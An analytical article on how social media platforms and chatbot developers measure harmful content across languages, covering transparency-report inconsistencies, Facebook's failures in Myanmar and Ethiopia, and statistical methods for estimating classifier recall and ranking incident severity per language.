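Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the reports of the eight largest social media platforms and found problems in all of them. Facebook and Instagram gave the accuracy of their automated moderation in all 24 languages. LinkedIn covered 22 languages and X only 7. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. (The study contradicts itself about LinkedIn, which it elsewhere describes as reporting by country.)

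Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language. Belgium has three official languages, and a figure for Germany would combine posts in German, Turkish and Arabic. Snapchat said that it generally doesn't track the language of its content.

Other parts of the reports also look unreliable. Platforms must send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, so the figures in the reports and the database should match. YouTube reported making about 30 million decisions about users' content on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database holds about 170,000. For LinkedIn, the figures are 4 million and 150,000.

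### What the accuracy figures leave out

Trujillo and colleagues compare the platforms' overall figures rather than figures for each language, but the overall figures still show a problem that would affect any comparison between languages. Accuracy here means the share of all items that the software labelled correctly.

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
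|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | At most 2% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible (145%) |

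The last column isn't in the reports, but it follows from the other three. Suppose a share *s* of the items in the test data broke the rules. With recall *r*, the software misses *s* × (1 − *r*). With precision *P*, it wrongly flags *s* × *r* × (1 − *P*) / *P*. Together these errors must equal 1 − *A*, where *A* is the accuracy, so

*s = (1 − A) / [1 − r + r × (1 − P) / P]*

For X, that is 0.0116 / 0.0155, or about 75%.

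Far fewer than 75% of posts on X and 96% of posts on TikTok break the platforms' rules, so these companies probably measured recall mainly on posts that software, users or reviewers had already flagged. Facebook's data seem closer to ordinary traffic, where harm is harder to find, which may help explain why its recall was 52% and TikTok's was 93.8%.

The calculation assumes that a company's three figures describe the same items. Snapchat's figures can't, because no single set of items could produce all three. Other figures may be averages across languages or countries, and YouTube reported ranges, so the percentages in the last column are rough.

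YouTube's software apparently caught only about one in 700 of users' rule-breaking items. Its accuracy was still 98.9%, the same as if it had flagged nothing.

Measuring recall only on posts that someone has found can even reverse a comparison between languages. Suppose a platform has these posts in English and Maltese:

| | English | Maltese |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 10,000 | 100 |
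| Caught by software | 6,000 | 20 |
| Missed by software but reported by users | 3,000 | 5 |
| Never found | 1,000 | 75 |
| Recall among posts that someone found | 67% | 80% |
| True recall | 60% | 20% |

The platform would report better recall in Maltese, though its software catches a third as much of the harm in that language. To get the true figures, it would have to sample unflagged posts too, as Pinterest does when it measures prevalence.

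Error rates based on appeals have the same weakness. People file these appeals when a platform removes their posts, so the rates can reflect wrongful removals but not harmful posts that stayed up.

### Reviewers by language

Moderator staffing differs widely between languages. X's first report under the act, in late 2023, listed 2,294 moderators whose main language was English, 81 for German, 52 for French and one each for Dutch and Polish. When the one Polish moderator was off work, X had no moderator whose main language was Polish to review posts.

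Headcounts are hard to compare, though. Trujillo and colleagues note that a moderator proficient in three languages may be counted three times. In the reports for late 2025, Facebook's parent company Meta classed all its moderators as proficient in English, but only 4% worked exclusively in English. Some of Meta's Spanish and Portuguese speakers also handle posts from outside the EU, so counting them all overstates the attention EU posts get. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators as working in no particular language, without explaining what they do. X reported a higher number of English-speaking moderators than its total number of moderators.

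Chatbot developers publish nothing comparable. Outsiders don't know how many people at Anthropic or OpenAI can read a flagged conversation in Burmese.

### Facebook in Myanmar and Ethiopia

The best-known failures of this kind involved people's posts in Myanmar. Facebook hired BSR, a consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights there while the army was persecuting the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment: Facebook in Myanmar* (2018) concluded that people had used the platform to incite violence, and Facebook accepted that it hadn't done enough to prevent this.

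One reason Facebook missed harmful posts in Burmese was that it had too few reviewers who could read them. Reuters found in 2018 that only two Burmese speakers were reviewing problem posts in early 2015. By November 2018, Facebook had 99. Reuters also found a post calling for the killing of Muslims that Facebook's software had translated into English as a remark about a rainbow, so a reviewer who relied on the translation would have left the post up.

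Text encoding caused further problems in Myanmar, where many people encoded Burmese letters in Zawgyi rather than Unicode, the international standard. The same text can look identical on screen but be stored as different characters, so a classifier trained on one encoding may fail on the other.

Facebook reported progress using its proactive rate, the share of the posts it acted on that it had found before anyone reported them. For hate speech in Myanmar, the rate rose from 13% in late 2017 to 63% in the third quarter of 2018, when Facebook acted on about 64,000 posts. Its software had probably improved a great deal, but the rate leaves out every hateful post that neither the software nor a user found, and it would also rise if users gave up on reporting.

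Internal documents reported by Reuters in 2021 showed that in 2020 Facebook had no classifiers for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, Ethiopia's two most widely spoken languages. The company said it had since added them. A war in northern Ethiopia began in November 2020 and lasted two years.

Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) concluded that Meta had contributed to abuses against the Tigrayan people during the war. Amnesty blamed poor moderation and Facebook's recommendation algorithms, which spread hateful posts. The title refers to Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor killed in November 2021 after Facebook posts identified him. His son had reported the posts. Eight days after the killing, Facebook told him it had removed one of them.

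In this case someone had found the harm and reported it to Facebook, so the company needed not only a better classifier but also reviewers who could read the report and act on it in time.

Neither assessment estimated the share of hate speech in Burmese or Amharic that Facebook missed. They are strong evidence that the company had too little capacity in those languages, but they don't provide a recall estimate for correcting a count.

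### Arabic and Hebrew

In a partly contrasting case from May 2021, many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts during fighting between Israel and Palestinian armed groups. Meta commissioned a review from BSR, which published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* in 2022.

BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic than in Hebrew. Meta had also detected potentially harmful posts on its own at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so more harmful Hebrew posts stayed up.

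Meta's Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect. Meta had trained it partly on reviewers' past decisions, and some of those reviewers didn't know the dialect well. Meta also didn't always send posts to reviewers who spoke the right dialect. In another error, a contractor added the hashtag for the al-Aqsa mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, to a list of blocked terms after finding a similar name on a US sanctions list.

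Suppose 1,000 posts in Arabic and 1,000 in Hebrew broke Meta's rules. If Meta correctly removed 700 in Arabic and 200 in Hebrew, and wrongly removed another 300 in Arabic and 10 in Hebrew, it would count 1,000 removals in Arabic and 210 in Hebrew. Anyone who measured harm by removals would conclude that Arabic had almost five times as much as Hebrew.

Arabic speakers still faced errors in this case, although Arabic has far more speakers and online text than Hebrew. Whether Meta had built a classifier for a language, and whose dialect it was trained on, mattered more than the number of speakers or the amount of text online.

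### Four studies of moderation outside Europe and North America

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, studied the moderation of posts in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua in a series of reports in 2024 and 2025. Its researchers surveyed users and interviewed people who work on moderation.

The Maghrebi study found that moderators in North Africa had to judge posts from across the Arab world, including in dialects they didn't speak. These moderators would all count as Arabic speakers in an official staffing table. Tunisian Arabic and Gulf Arabic can differ enough that a reviewer fluent in one misses an insult in the other.

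In several of the languages, users changed spellings or swapped letters for symbols to stop software from removing their posts. Some did this to spread abuse and others because they expected the software to make mistakes. Either way, a classifier's recall would probably fall over time unless the company kept testing it on recent posts.

The studies also found that most large companies apply one set of moderation rules worldwide, while JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, relies on local moderators who know Kiswahili and the country's politics. The researchers found little sign that large platforms had any dedicated moderation for Quechua, which millions of people in the Andes speak.

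Surveys and interviews are a good way to learn how the work is done and why it goes wrong, but they can't show how often it goes wrong. People who have had posts removed may also be more eager than others to take part.

### How far the lessons apply to chatbots

Some of these problems arise whether a person or an AI wrote the text. A chatbot developer without a Hebrew classifier would undercount harmful Hebrew replies for the same reason that Meta left up harmful Hebrew posts. If the developer sent conversations in Tunisian Arabic to a reviewer from the Gulf, some labels would be wrong. And if it measured recall only on conversations that its software or its users had flagged, its estimate would be too high, as TikTok's and X's probably are.

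Disguised spellings are probably rare in a chatbot's replies, but a classifier that screens users' requests could encounter them, as classifiers that screen posts do.

The public is likely to report harmful replies from chatbots much less than harmful posts on social media. In Myanmar and Ethiopia, people saw hateful posts and complained, even if Facebook responded late. A chatbot's reply normally has one reader, and someone who asked for instructions to hurt another person has no reason to report getting them. The Turkish case is unusual because Grok replies in public, so the case is a poor guide to how quickly outsiders would notice a failure in ChatGPT or Claude.

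Harm also spreads differently through social media than through private AI replies. Facebook's algorithm can recommend a post to thousands of people, and Amnesty's criticism of Meta was largely about such recommendations. A private reply doesn't spread this way, but a faulty update can produce similar replies in thousands of separate conversations at once.

Chatbot developers can send their model the same requests again in Burmese and check how many of the harmful replies their classifier catches, before a prosecutor or a journalist finds the problem. This is a big advantage over Facebook, which couldn't rerun the events of 2017 in Myanmar to see what its software had missed.

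## Estimating the rate in each language and judging severity

A company with fluent readers and access to its own logs can estimate the rate of harm in each language, but a random sample of 10,000 conversations from all languages may include only about 50 in a less-used language. If 0.3% of the conversations in that language are harmful, there is an 86% chance that a sample of 50 will include no harmful ones.

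A company that finds no harm in 50 conversations learns very little about the true rate. If the rate is *p*, the chance of finding no harm in *n* random conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So a company that finds no cases in *n* conversations can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. This limit is 6% for 50 conversations, or 20 times the true rate in this example, and 0.1% for 3,000 conversations.

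The rule assumes that readers recognise every harmful conversation they see. If they recognise only 80%, the limit for 3,000 conversations rises to about 0.125%.

### Sampling each language separately

In the earlier example, there were 800,000 conversations a day in English, 150,000 in other well-resourced languages and 50,000 in low-resource languages. A proportional sample of 9,000 would include 450 from the low-resource group, whose true rate of harmful outputs is 0.3%. The margin of error for that group would be about half a percentage point, which is more than the rate itself. With a stratified sample of 3,000 from each group, it would fall to about 0.2 points.

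To get a worldwide figure, the company has to weight each group's rate by its share of traffic, *W*:

*overall rate = W₁ × p₁ + W₂ × p₂ + W₃ × p₃*

With the true rates, the traffic-weighted average is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 0.3%, or 0.11%. Pooling the three samples without weighting would give 0.17%, because low-resource languages make up a third of the sample but only a twentieth of the traffic.

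The worldwide figure's margin of error is about 35% wider than with a proportional sample of the same size, because the company reads fewer English conversations. A company that needs both a worldwide figure and one for each language can keep its ordinary sample and read extra conversations in the smaller languages.

Dobi and colleagues suggest larger samples for finer breakdowns. For rare harms, they suggest stratifying the sample or combining a week's data. Their example configurations for Pinterest label between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day. Even a sample of 100,000, drawn in proportion to traffic, would include only 500 items in a language that accounts for 0.5% of traffic.

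Stratifying also depends on accurate language tags. If software tags conversations in romanised Hindi as English, they go to English readers, who may discard them. A separate group for mixed and unidentified text avoids this. Languages written in two scripts may need two groups, since a classifier's recall can differ greatly between scripts.

### Finding what the classifier missed

Within each language, fluent readers need to review both flagged and unflagged conversations. Suppose the classifier flags 294 of the 50,000 low-resource conversations, and 45 of those are harmful. The readers review all 294, plus 3,000 chosen at random from the 49,706 that it didn't flag. If 105 of the 49,706 are harmful, the readers will typically find about six of them in the sample.

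Scaling the six cases up to all the unflagged conversations gives an estimated 99 missed cases. This brings the estimated total to 144, the rate to 0.29% and the recall to 31%. The true values are 150, 0.3% and 30%, so all three estimates are close.

Six cases is a small basis for an estimate, though. The number missed could plausibly be from about 36 to 216, which puts the recall between 17% and 55%. Even the top of that range is well below the 90% that the company measured in English. Repeating this every day for a week would narrow the margin of error on the number of missed cases to roughly 30% either way.

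The estimate mainly requires readers' time. At two minutes per conversation, 3,294 conversations take 110 hours, or nearly three weeks for one full-time reader. Twenty languages would take 2,200 hours. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with a language model costs about 95% less than human review, but a company can rely on the model's Yoruba labels only after Yoruba readers have measured the errors in them.

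The company can check recall more cheaply by having native speakers write harmful replies and running the classifier on them. If it catches 60 of 200, its recall on such texts is probably between 24% and 37%, a much narrower range than live traffic gives. Even 30 texts would reveal a drop from 90% to 30%. But the written texts may not resemble what the chatbot produces, so the company still needs some unflagged conversations from its logs.

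### Pooling languages, and admitting gaps

A company can save money by pooling related languages. If it reads 300 conversations in each of ten languages, weights the results by each language's traffic, and finds no harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.1% for the pooled rate but only 1% for the rate in any one language. One language could be far worse than the rest without affecting the pooled result much.

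Pooling languages makes most sense when the classifier and the chatbot each perform similarly across them. A shared language family is only weak evidence of this, since even two dialects of Arabic may need separate readers.

Statisticians often pull each language's estimate towards the group average, most strongly where the sample is small. This makes the estimates steadier, but it will understate an unusually serious problem in a language with little data. Pooling several weeks of data from one language avoids that, but takes longer.

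If a company has nobody who can read a language, it should report the rate for that language as "not measured" and state the language's share of traffic. Suppose readers cover 97% of conversations and find a rate of 0.11%. If the rate in the other 3% were anywhere between zero and 1%, the worldwide rate would be between 0.107% and 0.137%. The gap has little effect on the worldwide figure, but speakers of the unread languages could be encountering harm about nine times as often as everyone else.

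### Why the worst language in a ranking may not be worse

Once a company has a figure for each language, it will want to compare the best and the worst. Chance alone can make that gap large. In simulations, Sabadin and co-authors gave every language the same true error rate of 10% and recorded the average difference between the highest and lowest measured rates, in percentage points:

| Cases per language | 5 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
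|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 400 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 800 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

With ten languages and 100 cases each, a 9-point gap is no evidence that any language is worse off. Adding languages makes an extreme result more likely to occur by chance.

Bootstrapping, the usual way to put a confidence interval around such a gap, also fails. It involves redrawing the data at random many times and measuring how much the result varies. In the simulations, 95% bootstrap intervals contained a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time. They never contained a true gap of zero, because the highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative.

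The researchers recommend a permutation test instead. The company shuffles the results among the languages, keeping the number of cases in each language the same, and recalculates the gap. After thousands of shuffles, it knows what gaps to expect if language made no difference. The researchers found that Qwen3Guard 8B's false positive rates differed by 11.2 points across eleven languages, slightly less than the 11.6 expected by chance. They also advise publishing each language's error rate with its number of cases and a Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works well for small samples.

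With about 200 cases per language, there is an 80% chance of detecting that one language has an error rate of 20% when the others have 10%. If its rate is 15%, the same chance of detection takes about 800 cases. To compare recall, all of these cases have to be harmful. If 0.3% of conversations are harmful, readers would have to go through about 67,000 to find 200 harmful ones, more than the low-resource group produces in a day. Companies will therefore have to measure modest differences in recall mainly with texts written for the purpose.

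These sample sizes also assume that cases are independent. In the researchers' test, the hateful texts came from so few templates that the gap expected by chance was about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent texts. Cases in logs can be related too. For example, 200 harmful replies to one persistent user are weak evidence of how the classifier handles replies to other users.

The same effect occurs in estimates of prevalence. Suppose ten languages all have a true rate of 0.1% and the company reads 3,000 conversations in each. On average, the language with the highest count will have about six harmful conversations and the one with the lowest will have fewer than one. The company would see rates of roughly 0.2% and 0.02%, and might investigate a difference that doesn't exist.

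### How an undercount changes an incident's severity

Companies often rank incidents by size, so missed cases can lower an incident's rank. Consider two failures on the same day:

| | Failure A, in English | Failure B, in one low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 800,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmful outputs | 200 | 400 |
| True rate | 0.025% | 0.8% |
| Classifier's recall | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Counted, after removing false positives | 180 | 120 |
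| Measured rate | 0.023% | 0.24% |

If the company treats anything above 150 cases as high severity, it will rank A higher than B, even though B produced twice as many harmful outputs, at 32 times the rate.

Dividing each count by its recall gives 200 for A and 400 for B, which puts B first. Ranking by measured rate also puts B first, even without a correction, because B's measured rate is about ten times A's. A rough estimate of recall is enough here. If the company knew only that recall in B's language was between 17% and 55%, B's corrected count would be between about 220 and 710, and even 220 is above A's 200.

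Low recall also delays detection. Suppose a chatbot produces 20 harmful outputs a day in each of two languages, and an alarm goes off after 90 confirmed cases in either language. If recall is 0.9 in the first language, the company confirms 18 cases a day and the alarm goes off after five days, when the chatbot has produced 100 harmful outputs in that language. If recall is 0.3 in the second, the company confirms six a day and the alarm goes off after 15 days, when the chatbot has produced 300.

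The delay is far longer if the languages have the same rate of harm but different amounts of traffic. English has 16 times as many conversations as the low-resource group in this example, so the alarm would take 48 times as long to go off in that group.

An alarm based on relative change depends less on recall. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested escalation rules on ten AI incidents. They argue that for harms that continue at a low level, the useful trigger is an abnormal change in rate, severity or distribution. Banks similarly act on fraud when losses exceed a set tolerance.

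If recall stays at 0.3, readers remove the false positives, and harm in the low-resource group doubles, the group's daily count rises from 45 to 90. This is easy to see in the group's own figures, but the worldwide count rises only from 885 to 930, or 5%. If nobody removes the false positives, the group's count rises from 294 to 339, only 15%, and staff may mistake the increase for ordinary variation. The company therefore needs a separate baseline for each language. Gomez and colleagues warn that reliable baselines require sustained data collection, and that developers hold most of the data.

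A small sample can help on the first day of an investigation. Reading 300 random conversations in a language takes about ten hours at two minutes each. If failure B occurs in that language, the reviewer has a 91% chance of finding at least one case. The same sample would probably miss failure A, which affects only one conversation in 4,000. However, failure A occurs in the language where the classifier works best.

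A company that keeps separate figures for each language shouldn't treat one failure as many small ones. If a faulty update causes 40 confirmed cases in each of 12 languages, no language reaches the cut-off of 150, even though the total is 480. Gomez and colleagues criticise existing AI rules for judging incidents one at a time, and recommend assessing incidents with a common cause together. Their example is the wave of non-consensual sexualised images that Grok users generated, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. They suggest that each image might score 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, while the whole wave would score 4 or 5.

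### What published severity scales count

Published scales for AI incidents have different purposes. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge future risks using five levels of harm. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores reported incidents from 1 to 5. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) defines six levels for assessing a system's possible effects. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, has used its own levels.

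Governments have set thresholds too. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines critical safety incidents. The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents, and draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) repeats the definition. China's cybersecurity standards body published a guide in 2025, which MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) summarises.

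| Scale or rule | What decides the level, or whether it applies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | For privacy, up to 1,000 people is minor, up to 1 million substantial, and more is severe | Mostly totals |
| MIT Risk Repository | Harm from negligible to catastrophic; a separate view shows incidents affecting over 1,000 or 1 million people | Totals and type of harm |
| *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* | Deaths, damage in dollars and lost jobs, plus descriptions of social effects | Mostly totals |
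| AI Incident Database | "Severe" means a few people gravely injured or killed, or disruption across a region or country | Totals and geography |
| SB 53, as Gomez and colleagues describe it | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage | Totals |
| EU AI Act | A death, serious harm to health, infringement of fundamental rights, or other listed harms | Type of harm |
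| Chinese guide | Importance of the service and data, and business losses | Importance and losses |

None of these thresholds depends on the rate of harm within a language, which can limit how high an incident ranks. On the privacy scale that Saeri and colleagues used, a leak affecting 1,000 people is minor even if they are nearly everyone who uses the chatbot in their language. A leak confined to a language with fewer than a million users can't rank above substantial.

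The same scale has levels for discrimination, from noticeable bias to systemic oppression, that don't depend on how many people are affected. A company could use those levels if it regards weaker protection for one language as discrimination, though their descriptions are vague. The AI Incident Database's regional criterion could also apply to a language spoken mainly in one area.

The EU definition avoids the problem of size, because a single death can make an incident serious in any language, but someone still has to find the case. The AI Act also defines a "widespread infringement", which concerns harm to the collective interests of individuals, so at least one category in the law is not limited to harm to separate victims.

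The scales aren't independent of one another, because Saeri and colleagues and the MIT tracker both drew on work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* left severity and the spread of harm to later versions, and the numerical cut-offs came afterwards.

Some scales are also too coarse to distinguish between most incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) rated 96% of one set of vehicle incidents negligible or minor. If most harmful chatbot replies also fell into the lowest levels, staff would need another way to decide which to investigate first, most obviously the raw count.

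Frameworks that record who was harmed don't automatically fix this. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) puts severity and affected groups under separate headings, so a report can identify a group without changing the severity. *AI Harmonics* (2025) measures how concentrated each type of harm is among particular groups, but it relies on recorded incidents. If a classifier misses most of the harm to Amharic speakers, they will appear to be one of the less affected groups.

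Gomez and colleagues propose adjusting severity for vulnerability, since the same content can do more harm to a child or to someone with psychosis. They don't mention language. A company could extend the adjustment to people whose language has no working safety classifier, but if it had already corrected the figures for low recall, it would have to avoid counting the same problem twice.

EU rules for banks and other financial firms use both totals and shares. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), a computer incident meets the threshold for clients if it affects more than 10% of the clients using the service or more than 100,000 clients. Using both lets the rule cover serious incidents at small firms as well as large ones. Smaller incidents count as one major incident if they share an apparent root cause, happen at least twice in six months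 and are major when taken together.

A chatbot developer adapting these numbers would need to replace the 10% with a much lower percentage, measured within each language. The 10% refers to all clients, so a failure affecting every Kazakh speaker might still fall below it. Even applied to each language separately, 10% would miss rare harms such as failure B, which affects only 0.8% of conversations.

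When firms can't determine the number of affected clients, the financial rules also require them to estimate it using data from comparable periods. This is better than entering zero. For a chatbot, though, an estimate for Burmese that used the recall for English would repeat the original error.

### The case for ranking by total harm

A company has good reason to put total harm first. If one failure seriously harms 1,000 English speakers and another does the same to 100 Kazakh speakers, a company with only one team to assign will prevent more harm by fixing the English failure. This is true even if the Kazakh failure has a much higher rate, because each person harmed matters equally, whichever language they speak.

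Rates are also unstable in languages with little traffic. One harmful output in 100 conversations is a rate of 1%, which is 40 times the rate of failure A. With hundreds of small languages, a rule based only on rates would trigger urgent incidents every day, many of them based on a single case.

But this argument supports ranking by the true total, which a raw count doesn't give. That ranking would put failure B ahead of failure A, because B produced 400 harmful outputs and A produced 200. The argument also assumes that harm adds up, but a hundred replies inciting violence against one small community during a war could be more dangerous than a hundred scattered across the world.

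False alarms are a more practical objection to lowering the cut-off for small languages. The classifier in the earlier example wrongly flags about 250 conversations in low-resource languages a day, so a company that counted raw flags would exceed the cut-off of 150 every day, even when nothing had gone wrong. Gomez and colleagues point out that escalation becomes meaningless if the alarm is always on.

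Reading those 250 conversations would take more than eight hours a day. If the company has only one fluent reader in a language, that person would have no time left to look for harm in unflagged conversations or to measure recall. Raising the threshold would free some time but lower recall further. The company could also free time by having the reader check a random half of the flagged conversations, then doubling the number of confirmed cases to estimate the total among all those flagged.

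A company could combine the two approaches by escalating a failure if either its recall-corrected total exceeds 300 a day or readers confirm at least 20 cases in one language at a measured rate above 0.1%. Failure B would meet both conditions, and failure A would meet neither. A single harmful output in 100 conversations wouldn't trigger the rule, but the company should investigate any death or other grave injury regardless of the count.
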